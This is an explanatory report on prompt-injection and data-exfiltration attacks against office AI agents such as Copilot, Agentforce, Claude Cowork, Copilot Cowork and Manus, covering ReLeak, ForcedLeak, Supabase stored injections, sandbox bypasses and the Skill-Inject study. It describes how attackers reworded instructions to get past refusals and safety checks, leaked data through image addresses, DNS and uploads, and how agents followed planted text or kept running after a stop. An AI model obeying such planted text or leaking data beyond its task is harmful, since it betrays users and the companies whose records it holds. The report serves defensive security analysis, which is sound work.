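On 3 December 2026, the team that found EchoLeak published three new zero-click attacks on Copilot. The team had become Cato AI Labs after the network security company Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents the attacks as a sequel to EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the researchers used AI agents to write malicious prompts and test them on Copilot.

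All three began with an email to an employee. When Copilot later processed the email as part of an ordinary request, it followed the email's instructions, and Microsoft's XPIA protections failed to prevent this. Copilot refused a direct instruction but obeyed one that the researchers had presented as a "routine business requirement" needed to complete the user's task. TechRadar, which quotes this finding from Cato's report, adds that Copilot didn't ask the victim before sending the information out.

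Copilot refused the direct instruction, which suggests its defences had some effect. But in both cases the email came from a stranger and should have had no authority. This fits Ye and colleagues' argument that current defences mostly recognise familiar attacks and do not reliably track where a text came from. However, a single comparison can't establish how often either wording would work.

The researchers then got the data out in three ways:

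- **Through Bing (CVE-2026-124115).** Copilot put confidential information into the address of an image in its answer. Bing fetched the image and so passed the information to the attacker's server. TechRadar names Teams as the service involved, but both Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* name Bing.
- **Through a new document (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a file that contained the attacker's address with the information in it. Microsoft's background software processed the file and visited the address, and Punto Informatico notes that this could happen after the conversation had ended. It worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.
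- **Through the code interpreter (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot ran Python code that sent the information straight to an outside server. Microsoft's documentation stated that the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic.

The route through Bing resembles the one in SearchLeak, which Microsoft had fixed less than two months before Cato began to report its findings. The document route avoids the content security policy because that policy controls only what the user's browser loads, and here Microsoft's servers made the request. Lahav had needed to break out of the sandbox to reach the internet, while Cato's researchers found a way past its network restrictions. On 24 June, another security firm, PromptArmor, had reported a network bypass in Copilot Cowork, a separate agent, and Microsoft had dealt with it by 19 August.

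Each ReLeak attack worked independently. An attacker could in principle have combined them to have another way to get data out if one failed, but Cato didn't demonstrate all three together.

| Attack | Where the attacker put the instructions | What the victim did | How the data left | Reported | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Email | Asked Copilot a question | Image request through Teams | January 2025 | May 2025 |
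| ChatMate | Word document | Uploaded it to Copilot | From the sandbox through its host machine | 10 February 2026 | 19 March and mid-April 2026 |
| SearchLeak | Link to Copilot's search page | Clicked the link | Image request through Bing | Not stated by Varonis | Early June 2026 |
| ReLeak, Bing | Email | Gave Copilot an ordinary task | Image request through Bing | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 15 November 2026 |
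| ReLeak, documents | Email | Gave Copilot an ordinary task | Background processing of a new file | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, code | Email | Gave Copilot an ordinary task | Code in the sandbox | 29 July to 20 August 2026 | 17 September 2026 |

Infosecurity Magazine describes Microsoft's reaction to ReLeak as prompt. The dates support this for the code interpreter, which Microsoft fixed between four and just over seven weeks after the report. The other two fixes took at least eleven weeks, and perhaps fifteen. When Cato published, the public catalogue still had only reserved numbers for these two, without details.

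Cato's researchers concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits from a pessimistic conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that Microsoft's defences have evolved, and they had to find new wording and new ways to get data out. But after more than a year of repairs, an outsider who knew only an employee's email address could still use that employee's Copilot to steal data.

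### Which failure Microsoft repaired

All of these attacks depended on Copilot acting on an attacker's text and on another part of Microsoft's system then letting the data out. Microsoft fixed the second failure in the cases where the published accounts make clear what it repaired.

The clearest case is ChatMate, for which Lahav lists five underlying faults, all in Microsoft's cloud software. The list doesn't include Copilot's tendency to follow hidden text in a Word document. Similarly, ReLeak's three catalogue numbers each cover a different route for getting data out, although all three attacks began with the same weakness in how Copilot handled email. Microsoft may also have adjusted the model or the classifier.

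The researchers who found EchoLeak and SearchLeak report that Microsoft fixed both, but not how. According to Varonis, SearchLeak needed every one of its steps, so blocking any of them would have stopped it. For example, Microsoft could have stopped Copilot from treating a search phrase in a link as an instruction. That is an ordinary software change that would barely affect users. There is no equivalent change for email, because Copilot has to read email to do its job.

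Engineers can test whether they have closed a route out for data, for example by checking whether Teams still fetches an outside address for Copilot's page. The result doesn't depend on how an attacker words an email. But there are many routes to close. Copilot's page trusted a long list of Microsoft services, and in ReLeak, the useful features for creating files and running code provided two more routes. Cato's researchers expect the problem to grow as Copilot gains more abilities.

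Microsoft's layers of defence made the attacks harder. Aim Labs had to evade the classifier, the filter for links and images, and the content security policy before EchoLeak worked, and its early versions still required the victim to click a link or accept an invitation. But both researchers and criminals can look for gaps in private. Lahav practised on his own Copilot, then found that he could rent the same type of sandbox directly from Microsoft's cloud service to study it. Cato used AI agents for much of its trial and error.

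Microsoft also says that Copilot can use only company data the user already has permission to view, according to People Matters. This limits the damage, and none of the people who found these attacks reports taking data beyond the victim's own access. But that access can be too broad, which People Matters blames on outdated sharing settings, public links and overly generous group permissions. Copilot could find a forgotten confidential file for an attacker much faster than the employee would.

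### Whether anyone was harmed

None of those who found these flaws report an actual theft through them. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Cato says only that it isn't aware of any customers affected by ReLeak, which is a weaker claim because a security firm can't see inside every company that uses Copilot. Victims might not have known either, because in EchoLeak, Copilot didn't list the email as a source and the stolen data left through a Microsoft service that companies use every day. Microsoft can check more easily because it runs both Copilot and that service. Varonis and Rubrik don't say whether anyone exploited SearchLeak or ChatMate before the fixes.

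## Instructions hidden in databases and customer records

Most of the attacks on Copilot started with an email or a document, which employees know can come from a stranger. Strangers can also add text to a company's database, which few employees think of as an inbox. When someone fills in a contact form or opens a support ticket, a program saves the text as a row. Days or months later, an employee asks an agent about recent enquiries, and the agent reads that row with the employee's permissions, or sometimes with an administrator's.

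An attack that hides instructions in a database row is a stored injection. The attacker submits the instructions once and waits for a routine query to retrieve them.

### From a form to a row

Suppose Maria's company has a support desk, where Tom looks after some of the customers and Priya looks after the rest. In simplified form, their records look like this:

| Customer | Handled by | Agreed discount | Latest ticket |
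|---|---|---|---|
| Ashdown Bakery | Tom | 5% | Last month's invoice is wrong |
| Birch Hotels | Priya | 18% | Please deliver on Thursdays |
| Corven Ltd | Tom | None | A question about opening hours, then planted instructions |
| Dale Clinics | Tom | 12% | Our manager is off sick, so please ring her deputy |

Corven, the attacker, has opened an account on the company's website, so it can write tickets and read the replies. It sends a ticket with a question about opening hours, followed by a request that any AI assistant include every customer's discount in the reply. The database only stores the text, so nothing happens when the ticket arrives. On Monday, Tom asks his agent to go through the new tickets and answer the simple ones, and the planted text enters the model's context along with the genuine messages.

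Aim Labs had to cover many subjects in its EchoLeak email because Copilot's search selects text by meaning. A support ticket is easier to get in front of a model because a database query returns every row that meets a condition, such as a date or status. An attacker who expects someone to ask for new tickets only has to submit one. The ticket also stays in the database. If the model doesn't follow the instructions the first time, the agent may retrieve them again when an employee asks about the month's complaints, perhaps after the employer has given the agent another tool.

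The filters that companies place in front of their websites are unlikely to stop the ticket, because they check for code fragments and other signs of hostile traffic, and the ticket contains ordinary sentences, as Trend Micro researcher Sean Park explains in *Pwning Agentic AI Part I*. Protection against SQL injection doesn't help either, because the agent still reads the message exactly as Corven wrote it.

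### The Supabase demonstration

Supabase provides databases for other companies' apps and websites. In 2025, researchers at General Analysis showed how a support ticket could lead an agent to copy private data out of a Supabase database. Willison (2025) pointed out that a single MCP server supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta in the demonstration.

In the demonstration, the attacker opens a ticket containing instructions for the agent. A developer then asks Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to list the latest tickets. Cursor fetches them through Supabase's MCP server. It then follows the attacker's instructions and reads a separate table of integration tokens, which are credentials that let one program use another. It adds the tokens to the ticket as a new message, and the attacker reopens the ticket to read them. The attacker needed no image, link or outside server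 to get the tokens, because the agent could write to a part of the database that the attacker could see.

Cursor is a tool for programmers, but this task, looking through support tickets, involved no programming. An office agent with the same database access would face the same risk.

Supabase databases can protect private rows with row-level security, which checks each row against a rule before returning it. In the table above, one rule might let customers see only their own row, and another might let employees see only the customers they handle. Corven would then see one row, Priya one and Tom three. But Cursor connected as `service_role`, a database role exempt from all such rules. Developers normally reserve this role for their own server programs, which have to work with everybody's data. It let the agent that read the attacker's ticket open the table of tokens, which the attacker couldn't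 open directly.

Supabase's September reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denies that MCP bypasses row-level security and says that the rules "remain fully enforced". General Analysis had written that Cursor's role bypasses them. The two accounts are compatible, since the database applied its rules to every role they covered and Cursor used one they didn't cover. Supabase acknowledges that the server had "a higher privilege" in this case, and says that no leak of a customer's data through MCP had been reported.

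Supabase mostly agreed with its critics on the larger point. It had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands in the data, and had checked that even weaker models resisted the attack. It had also tried using language models to detect dangerous text. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it".

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data, the live records a business uses. Programmers can often follow this advice because they can test a new form with invented customers. Tom needs Ashdown Bakery's real invoice to answer its complaint, so he can't follow it.

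Supabase also recommends that a person approve every tool call, but warns that people tire of this and may not see the whole call on their screen. A developer who reads the proposed query carefully might wonder why listing tickets requires reading a table of tokens, but Tom may not know how to read a database query.

### ForcedLeak: a sales enquiry with instructions inside

Companies buy Salesforce's Agentforce agents to work with live customer records, so the agents need access to production data. In September 2025, the security start-up Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack on these agents that began with Web-to-Lead, the public form for sales enquiries. According to Noma's report, which Nytro (2025) reposted on a forum as *ForcedLeak*, the form's fields for names, company and email address accepted between 40 and 80 characters. Noma put its instructions in the description field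 because it accepted 42,000 characters, enough for several thousand words.

The instructions had no effect until an employee had the agent read them. In Noma's test, the employee asked Agentforce to look up the lead by name, answer that person's questions and draft an email to them with the results. This is a believable request, but it also meant the agent was supposed to act on whatever the stranger had written. Noma had phrased its instructions as a list of questions, so the agent could treat them as part of the job. The test doesn't show that the attack would have worked if the employee had asked only for a summary.

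Some of the questions were harmless. Others had the agent collect the email addresses of the company's other leads and leak them through the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Salesforce, like Microsoft, allowed images only from listed domains. One of these had belonged to Salesforce, but its registration had lapsed, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News (2025). Noma could therefore receive the data at a domain that Salesforce's software still allowed.

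Noma's report gives the flaw a severity of 9.4 out of 10. The demonstration took only email addresses, but Noma warns that an attacker could also have obtained sales plans, internal messages and years of customer history. Noma sells security for AI agents, so it benefits when the risk seems severe.

Noma told Salesforce about the flaw on 28 July (Martin, 2025, *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*). Salesforce took back the lapsed domain and, on 8 September, began enforcing a list of Trusted URLs, the only outside addresses its agents could send output to. Administrators had to add every outside domain their agents needed or risk disrupting their service, according to TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI*.

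In August, between Noma's report and the new list, Salesforce had also made its standard agents ask for confirmation before they change a customer's contact details, cancel an order or reset a password. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection as the reason and don't mention Noma. Confirmation would not have stopped ForcedLeak, which changed no records. It also fails if the agent asks the wrong person, and a customer-service agent may be asking the attacker.

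Neither change removes planted text from the database. Noma therefore advised companies to search their existing leads for entries with unusual instructions or formatting. An agent could still read any entries they missed, which would become dangerous again if someone found another way to get data out.

### Later attacks through public forms

In April 2026, Capsule Security reported similar flaws in Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The company found that instructions in public forms could make agents send out company data. For Copilot Studio, the attacker could use a SharePoint form, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026). Both vendors issued patches, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

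In September 2026, a year after ForcedLeak, researchers disclosed another set of weaknesses in Agentforce, named SalesBleed. Poireault (2026) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* that these weaknesses exposed customer records through prompt injection and Domain Name System (DNS) lookups. DNS converts names such as example.com into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Whoever owns a domain can run the server that answers lookups for names under it. If a program looks up a name that contains a customer's details, that server receives the details, even if the program never opens a page there. A company that controls only which pages an agent can link to or load may therefore still leak data through DNS lookups.

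Salesforce has since applied stricter settings to at least one new product. By default, Agentforce Coworker, still in beta, removes web addresses that an administrator hasn't marked as trusted, according to Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)*. The instructions use the example of Google Docs, which many employees will need, but an administrator who trusts the whole service also trusts documents created there by strangers.

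### Damage to stored data

An attacker can damage a database without getting any data out. In a demonstration by Trend Micro, an agent read a support ticket during routine sorting and then encrypted every customer's email address in a Postgres database so that only the attacker could decrypt them. Park compares this to ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, but here the attacker had installed no malicious software. The agent used its own permissions and the database's own encryption functions, so a monitoring system that looks for unfamiliar programs would have found nothing.

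The company would notice this attack quickly and might recover the addresses from a backup. A smaller change could do more harm because it could go unnoticed. For instance, Corven might have the agent enter an 18% discount in Corven's own row, and Tom would probably assume a colleague had agreed to it.

Park also describes an attack in which hidden text in a passport image led an agent that extracts details for identity checks to leak other customers' records. Trend Micro tried this on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and reports full or partial success against nearly every vendor. This is evidence of a widespread weakness, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds. Trend Micro sells security products, and Park's claim that "your AI agent is already compromised" goes well beyond his evidence.

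### Read-only access

One common remedy is to let the agent read the database but not change it. Tom's agent could not then encrypt the customers' addresses or give Corven a discount. The Supabase attack would have failed when Cursor tried to write the tokens into the ticket. Willison notes that Supabase's documentation already recommended read-only mode.

An agent with read-only access can still read private rows and send them out another way. ForcedLeak sent data out through an image, and an agent with a mail connector could use an email. Supabase says prompt injection remains its "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

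Read-only restrictions can also fail. Park examined a popular MCP server for Postgres that was advertised as read-only. Someone had publicly described a way around the restriction more than a year earlier, but the version on Docker Hub, a site for sharing packaged software, still had the flaw. People had downloaded it more than 100,000 times, though this doesn't show how many companies used it with live data. Trend Micro reported the problem in January 2026, and the package disappeared from the site soon afterwards. Park argues that such a flaw can sit harmlessly for years because no employee would trigger it by accident, whereas an agent may run the necessary commands because a ticket describes them. Removing the agent's database account's permission to make changes is safer, because the database then rejects them whatever the MCP server lets through.

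Tom's agent also needs write access to answer tickets. His employer could let it only add replies, which would protect the customer records from damage. But the agent could still leak data in a reply, because Corven can read the replies to its own ticket. General Analysis got the tokens out this way.

### The employee's own permissions

The agent could connect to the database as the person using it instead of as an administrator. When Tom asks about tickets, the row-level rules would then limit the agent to his three customers, and Birch Hotels' 18% discount would stay private. In the Supabase demonstration, this would have protected the tokens unless the developer's own account had permission to read them.

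But Tom's agent could still tell Corven about the discounts for Ashdown Bakery and Dale Clinics. A stored injection works by getting an attacker's text to someone with more access, and almost every employee has more access than a customer. This remedy would probably not have stopped ForcedLeak, because salespeople are normally allowed to see their leads' email addresses. A sales director who asked the same question would expose more.

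The same permissions are much more effective when a customer talks to the agent directly. If the agent answers Corven with only Corven's access, it can retrieve only Corven's row, so a successful injection can't reveal anything about other customers.

Limits on an agent's access can fail if it can ask another agent for help. According to destinationCRM's *AI in CRM*, the security firm AppOmni found that hidden instructions in a support ticket could lead a basic agent to call on more powerful ones, which trusted it and gave it a customer's financial history. To prevent this, each agent would have to pass on the original user's permissions with its request, and the next agent would have to apply them.

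The system must also identify the user correctly. AppOmni found another flaw, BodySnatcher, that let an attacker with a supervisor's email address and a shared key give an agent orders as that supervisor, without a password. This attack requires no planted text, but it defeats permissions that depend on who is asking.

### Restricted views

A view is a saved query that people can use as if it were a table. Tom's employer could create one that shows customers and their tickets but leaves out the discounts, and give the agent access to that view alone. However often Corven reworded its ticket, it could not obtain a discount, because the agent would be unable to read any. A view without the integration tokens would have protected them in the same way.

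Views need careful setup because Postgres normally reads the underlying table with the permissions of the view's owner. If an administrator created the view, Tom's agent might see rows that row-level security would otherwise hide.

A view also can't leave out the tickets, because the agent's job is to read them. The tickets contain the planted text and often private information too. Corven could ask for other customers' messages instead of their discounts, and learn that the manager of Dale Clinics is ill. The agent will also need Ashdown Bakery's discount as soon as Tom wants help with the bakery's invoice.

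### Approved queries

Cursor could write and run its own database commands. A company can instead limit an agent to a short list of queries written by its programmers, such as one that finds an employee's new tickets and one that finds a customer's contact details. The model picks a query and supplies a value, such as a customer's name, and an ordinary program runs it. If no approved query opens the table of tokens or encrypts a column, instructions hidden in a ticket can't make the agent do either.

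The model still chooses the values, and planted text can influence that choice. Corven might get the agent to look up one customer after another until it had the whole list. The program can make this harder by filling in Tom's name itself and limiting the number of lookups per task.

Queries that change data need similar checks. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how a simple prompt injection made an agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0. A company may want its agent to book trips, so approving the action isn't enough. The program should take the price from the company's own records, not from the model.

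Limiting the agent to approved queries also makes it less useful. If Tom wants to know how many clinics have complained about late deliveries since March, and nobody has prepared a query for that, he will have to ask a programmer. Many companies connect an agent to a database so that employees can ask unexpected questions.

A commenter in the online discussion *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (2025) suggested using one model context to read tickets and a separate one to query the database, with conventional code between them to enforce rules. Cursor users couldn't do this because Cursor had only one context. For companies that run the whole system themselves, Supabase recommends CaMeL, a research design that separates untrusted text from decisions about which tools to use.

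Tom's employer could also limit each session to one customer. While the agent worked on Corven's ticket, the program would give it only Corven's record, although Tom can see two more. The reply then couldn't reveal another customer's data, whatever instructions the ticket contained. To find out which complaints were most common that month, Tom would need another session that could read all his tickets but couldn't send anything out. Corven's text could still distort the answer Tom got from that session.

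## Claude Cowork, Copilot Cowork and the limits of a code sandbox

Tom's agent worked inside a database, which can reject a forbidden query. Many office agents also write and run their own code, and a database's rules don't limit what that code does to a laptop or sends over the internet. Vendors try to contain the code by running it in a sandbox, as they do with coding agents.

### Where an office agent's code runs

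If Maria asks Claude Cowork to rename 300 scanned contracts and list their expiry dates in a spreadsheet, the agent can do the job quickly by writing and running a short program. Coding agents routinely work this way, and Anthropic announced that Cowork "is built on the very same foundations" as its coding agent, Claude Code, according to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork*. Anthropic also boasted that Claude Code had written Cowork in a week and a half, according to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*.

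Claude Code at first asked for permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) reports that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention the more they saw. Anthropic then added a sandbox that let the agent work freely in a project folder but blocked the network by default, which cut permission requests by 84%. Programmers can usually understand the remaining requests, but Anthropic didn't expect office workers to judge whether a command for deleting files was safe, so it gave Cowork limits that don't depend on anyone's approval.

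The first version of Cowork ran inside a virtual machine (VM), a simulated computer that runs on the user's real one and has its own operating system. Maria would choose a folder to share, and programs in the VM could not see the rest of her files. Her stored passwords and keys stayed outside the VM. Programs in the VM could contact only the internet addresses on an allowlist. Anthropic also added a read-only setting for shared folders and another that lets the agent edit files but not delete them.

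Anthropic later moved most of the agent out of the VM, leaving only code execution inside, because Cowork became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the desktop version reads shared files and fetches web pages outside the VM, on the computer itself, under a separate permission system. The security firm Pluto Security found that the desktop version also browses the web through the user's own Chrome, where they are already logged in to their accounts.

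### Stealing files through an approved address

In October 2025, three months before Cowork appeared, the researcher Johann Rehberger found a way to steal data from the sandbox in Anthropic's ordinary Claude chat. He describes it in Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*. By default, Claude's code could contact only a short list of addresses, most of them for downloading software. But the list included Anthropic's own address for programs that use Claude, where programs can also upload files. Each file goes to the account whose key is sent with the request.

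Rehberger planted instructions in a document, along with a key to his own account. When the victim asked Claude to analyse the document, Claude saved the victim's latest chat as a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. Each upload could be up to 30 MB. The attack worked on his first try, but Claude then refused repeatedly, apparently in part because the key was visible. Rehberger got past this by adding a lot of harmless code.

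Anthropic closed Rehberger's report within an hour, saying it was out of scope because it concerned model safety. On 30 October, five days after he sent it, the company acknowledged that it should have treated the report as a security matter. Rehberger had suggested restricting the sandbox so that Claude could contact only the logged-in user's account. Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 without fixing the problem.

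Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the same weakness in the new product. The victim shares a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates with Cowork, then uploads a Word document from the internet disguised as a skill file for property work. The attacker has hidden instructions in the document using tiny white text on a white background, with the lines squashed together.

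When the victim asks Cowork to analyse the folder using the skill, Claude uploads the largest file, a loan estimate, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never asks for approval. The attacker can then have Claude answer questions about the file, which contains parts of people's Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model, for this demonstration. In a separate test, it got Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model, to upload customer records after reading a malicious guide for software developers. PromptArmor gives no success rate for either attack.

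Anthropic had advised users not to give Cowork access to sensitive files and to watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". It had also encouraged them to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep private documents. Willison, whom PromptArmor quotes, thought it unfair to expect people who don't program to spot such actions. Maria would have had to suspect a command that sent a file to Anthropic, whose product she was using.

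### What Anthropic changed

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on 16 January that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the VM. By the end of May, the company had put a proxy, a program that relays network traffic, between the agent's code and Anthropic's address. The proxy passes on a request only if it carries the temporary token issued to that VM, so an upload with an attacker's key fails. Rehberger had suggested a similar fix in October.

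"The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes of the attack. The code had stayed in the VM and contacted only an approved address. Anthropic used to think of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", because a program can do anything an approved address allows.

The proxy prevents uploads to other people's Anthropic accounts, but the desktop version's allowlist also included GitHub and two large software libraries. Pluto Security found that the proxy inspected only traffic to Anthropic and passed on connections to these other sites without inspecting them. People can upload files to GitHub as well as download them. Rehberger had warned that other approved addresses might allow similar attacks, though he didn't demonstrate one.

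Anthropic has since moved most Cowork tasks to its own servers. According to its architecture overview, each session runs by default in a temporary cloud sandbox, and all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy outside the sandbox that the agent's code can't reconfigure. Network access is off by default on the Enterprise plan for large organisations. On the individual Pro and Max plans, only tasks started on a device before 6 October 2026 still use the local VM. Anthropic says it has fixed the January flaw, but doesn't say in the overview whether the cloud proxy also checks whose account an upload is going to.

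### Two attacks on Copilot Cowork

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork relies largely on Anthropic's Claude models. According to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026), it runs in a cloud sandbox and acts under the user's identity. It can therefore reach nearly everything the user can open in Microsoft 365, without the user choosing a folder first.

In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* described a theft that didn't require escaping the sandbox. Microsoft's documentation said the agent would ask before it sent an email or a Teams message. In practice, it sent messages to the user's own account without asking, and users couldn't change this. The exception seems reasonable, because a message to oneself shouldn't reveal anything to anyone else.

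But these messages could contain images from outside websites. In the demonstration, the victim has installed a skill file with planted instructions and asks the agent for a summary of the week's work. The agent collects links that let anyone download the victim's recent files without logging in. It puts the links into the addresses of images in a Teams message to the victim. When the victim opens the message, Teams requests the images and so sends the links to the attacker, who can then download the files.

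The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials. The planted text took up five of the skill file's 81 lines. The agent's record of its work never showed the contents of the Teams message. When PromptArmor tried the same text with Claude Opus 4.7 selected, the more capable model found and leaked more documents. People schedule jobs like weekly summaries, so the agent could leak new files every week with nobody watching.

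PromptArmor blamed the system's design rather than a specific bug. Administrators could block downloads from SharePoint, but employees could then not print the affected files or open them in Word and Excel.

PromptArmor's other attack did break the sandbox's network restrictions, as ChatMate and ReLeak also did in Copilot. In PromptArmor's *Copilot Cowork Sandbox Bypass Gives Attackers Remote Control*, the victim asks the agent to check a contract against a proposal, using a skill found online. A Copilot Cowork skill can include up to 20 extra files, and one of the files in this skill is a malicious script. The script writes a full report on the two documents, but it also connects to the attacker's server, fetches commands, runs them and sends back the results.

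The attacker could use this connection to read the victim's Outlook mail, SharePoint files, chat history and data from connected plugins. In the demonstration, PromptArmor listed the victim's messages and retrieved an email thread about a deal. Clicking the stop button didn't end the attack, because programs already running in the background continued after the agent stopped.

Training a model to resist planted instructions might not have helped, because the agent only had to run a script that came with the skill, which is a normal part of using one. Microsoft has since fixed the network flaw, but that alone would not prevent the May attack, in which the data left through Teams.

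Even a sandbox cut off from the internet may have access to services that an employer hasn't approved. PromptArmor's *Skill Accesses Deepseek Despite Copilot Cowork Admin Opt-out* reports that a skill could send questions to the DeepSeek model even if the employer hadn't opted in to using it and the user had no DeepSeek key.

### Manus: running an email as code

In both demonstrations against Copilot Cowork, the planted material came from a skill, although PromptArmor says the Teams attack could also have started from another source, such as a web page. Security researchers at Salt Labs used an email to run code through Manus, an AI agent that can connect to Gmail. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* described their work in October 2026.

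Salt Labs first sent an email containing a hidden instruction, and Manus warned the user that it was malicious. The researchers concluded that Manus had begun to follow the instruction before a safety check interrupted it. They wondered what would happen if the check didn't flag the text as dangerous.

They tried several disguises for it and eventually used an obscure style of JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, that needs only a few different characters. Manus decoded the text, apparently to display it, and in doing so ran it as a program. It warned the user only afterwards.

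The program was a harmless test, and TechRadar doesn't report that Salt Labs took any data. An attacker's options would have depended on what else the code could reach in Manus's environment. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's reward programme for security researchers and says the attack no longer works.

The safety check relied on recognising hostile text, and the researchers could keep changing the text until the check failed. A sandbox limits code whether or not anyone has recognised it as hostile, so it would still be useful if the check failed this way.

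### The Skill-Inject experiments

PromptArmor used a skill file, or a document posing as one, in its main demonstration against Claude Cowork and in both attacks on Copilot Cowork. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks more systematically. The agent's system prompt contains only a skill's name and a short description, and the agent opens the full instructions when a task seems to need them.

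The researchers took 23 skills for work such as document editing, payments and healthcare. They wrote 30 plainly harmful instructions, such as to delete all the user's files or lock them for ransom, and 41 that could be legitimate or harmful depending on the circumstances. One of the 41, in a skill for making presentations, was to upload a backup of every edited file to a particular server. A company might want this if it owned the server, but an attacker who owned it would receive the company's documents.

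The researchers combined these instructions with ordinary user requests to make 202 test cases. They ran the cases on three coding agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, with several models for each. They recorded whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the added instruction.

With no company policy to guide them, agents followed the ambiguous instructions in between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of cases. These figures are hard to interpret, because an agent with no reason to distrust the backup server might be right to use it. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with a rule in the system prompt that either forbade or authorised the action. For three of the models, they also added a sentence to the skill's description. The table shows how often those three models followed the ambiguous instructions on average.

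| Rule in the system prompt | Instruction in the skill file only | Extra sentence in the description |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.8% | 64.5% |
| Action forbidden | 26.1% | 43.7% |
| Action authorised | 43.1% | 50.1% |

Forbidding the action helped, but the agents still did it about a quarter of the time. Authorising it slightly lowered the rate in the first column, when it should have raised it to nearly 100%. The agents seem to have reacted to mentions of security without reliably working out what the rule allowed. The extra sentence worked even when the action was forbidden, probably because agents load a skill's description into the system prompt, which they learn to prioritise over other text.

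The plainly harmful instructions were a clearer test, since an agent should never follow them. Haiku 4.5 followed them in 8.5% of attempts, Opus 4.5 in 15.9%, GPT-5.2 in 18.3% and GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini in 68.3%. An attacker could improve these odds by trying an instruction in different places. When the researchers put each one in five places in a skill file, GPT-5.2 followed 38.9% of them at least once. This test used a smaller set of instructions, so the two GPT-5.2 figures aren't directly comparable.

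Hiding the harmful step in a script also raised the attack success rate, from 53.8% to 71.8% for ambiguous instructions and from 53.7% to 62.8% for plainly harmful ones. In many cases, the agent ran the script without reading it first.

These figures come from tests of coding agents, not of Claude Cowork or Copilot Cowork. Newer models may resist these attacks better, although Opus 4.7, which PromptArmor tricked in May, was newer than any model in the study. Schmotz and colleagues point out that their attacks were simple and that a real attacker could tailor one to a particular agent.

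### Why skill files are hard to screen

An email filter can treat any instruction to an AI assistant as suspicious, but the same filter would reject every skill, because a skill consists of instructions. Training a model to give little authority to outside text causes a similar problem, because an agent that ignored the instructions in skill files couldn't use the skills.

The filter would therefore have to separate good instructions from bad ones, and the file may not contain enough information to do this. The presentation skill doesn't show who owns the backup server or whether Maria's slides are confidential, so the same instruction could be safe at one company and leak confidential slides at another.

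Schmotz and colleagues tested language models as reviewers of skills before installation. The models approved between 88% and 99% of the clean skills and caught most of the altered ones, which would make them a useful first check. But most models still rejected skills with ambiguous instructions after the researchers supplied a policy that authorised the action. An employer relying on such a reviewer would have to overrule it regularly, and might then overrule a correct warning.

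Few employees will read 81 lines of instructions closely enough to notice five bad ones, and fewer can check a script. Their employer may not see the file. PromptArmor notes that Copilot Cowork loads skills automatically from a folder in each user's OneDrive, which limits administrators' oversight.

Schmotz and colleagues recommend treating skills as untrusted, giving each one only the access it needs, and having the system check for authorisation before actions that affect the outside world. If Microsoft had enforced such limits on the document-comparison skill, the attacker might have obtained the contract and the proposal but not the victim's mailbox.

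### What a sandbox can protect

A sandbox can protect a computer even when the model fails completely. In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed a colleague a prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task, but one step told Claude to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the colleague entered the prompt themselves, Anthropic's classifiers had nothing unusual to detect. A sandbox that hid the credentials or blocked the outside address would have prevented the theft, however the prompt was worded.

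This protection works only if the sandbox has no flaws. TechRadar reported in summer 2026 that researchers had made code escape Cowork's local VM and reach files across the Mac. Running the code in the cloud keeps it off the user's computer, but the agent can still open folders that the user has connected.

An office agent usually needs the data an attacker wants, unlike the credentials in Anthropic's test, which Claude didn't need for the job. Maria shares her contracts folder with Cowork so that it can read the prices, and a VM can't hide them without making the agent useless for that task. If the agent has a mail connector, it can leak the prices without running any code. In the cloud version of Cowork, connector requests run on Anthropic's servers, outside the code sandbox. To stop the agent from mailing the prices to a stranger, Maria's employer would have to restrict the connector.

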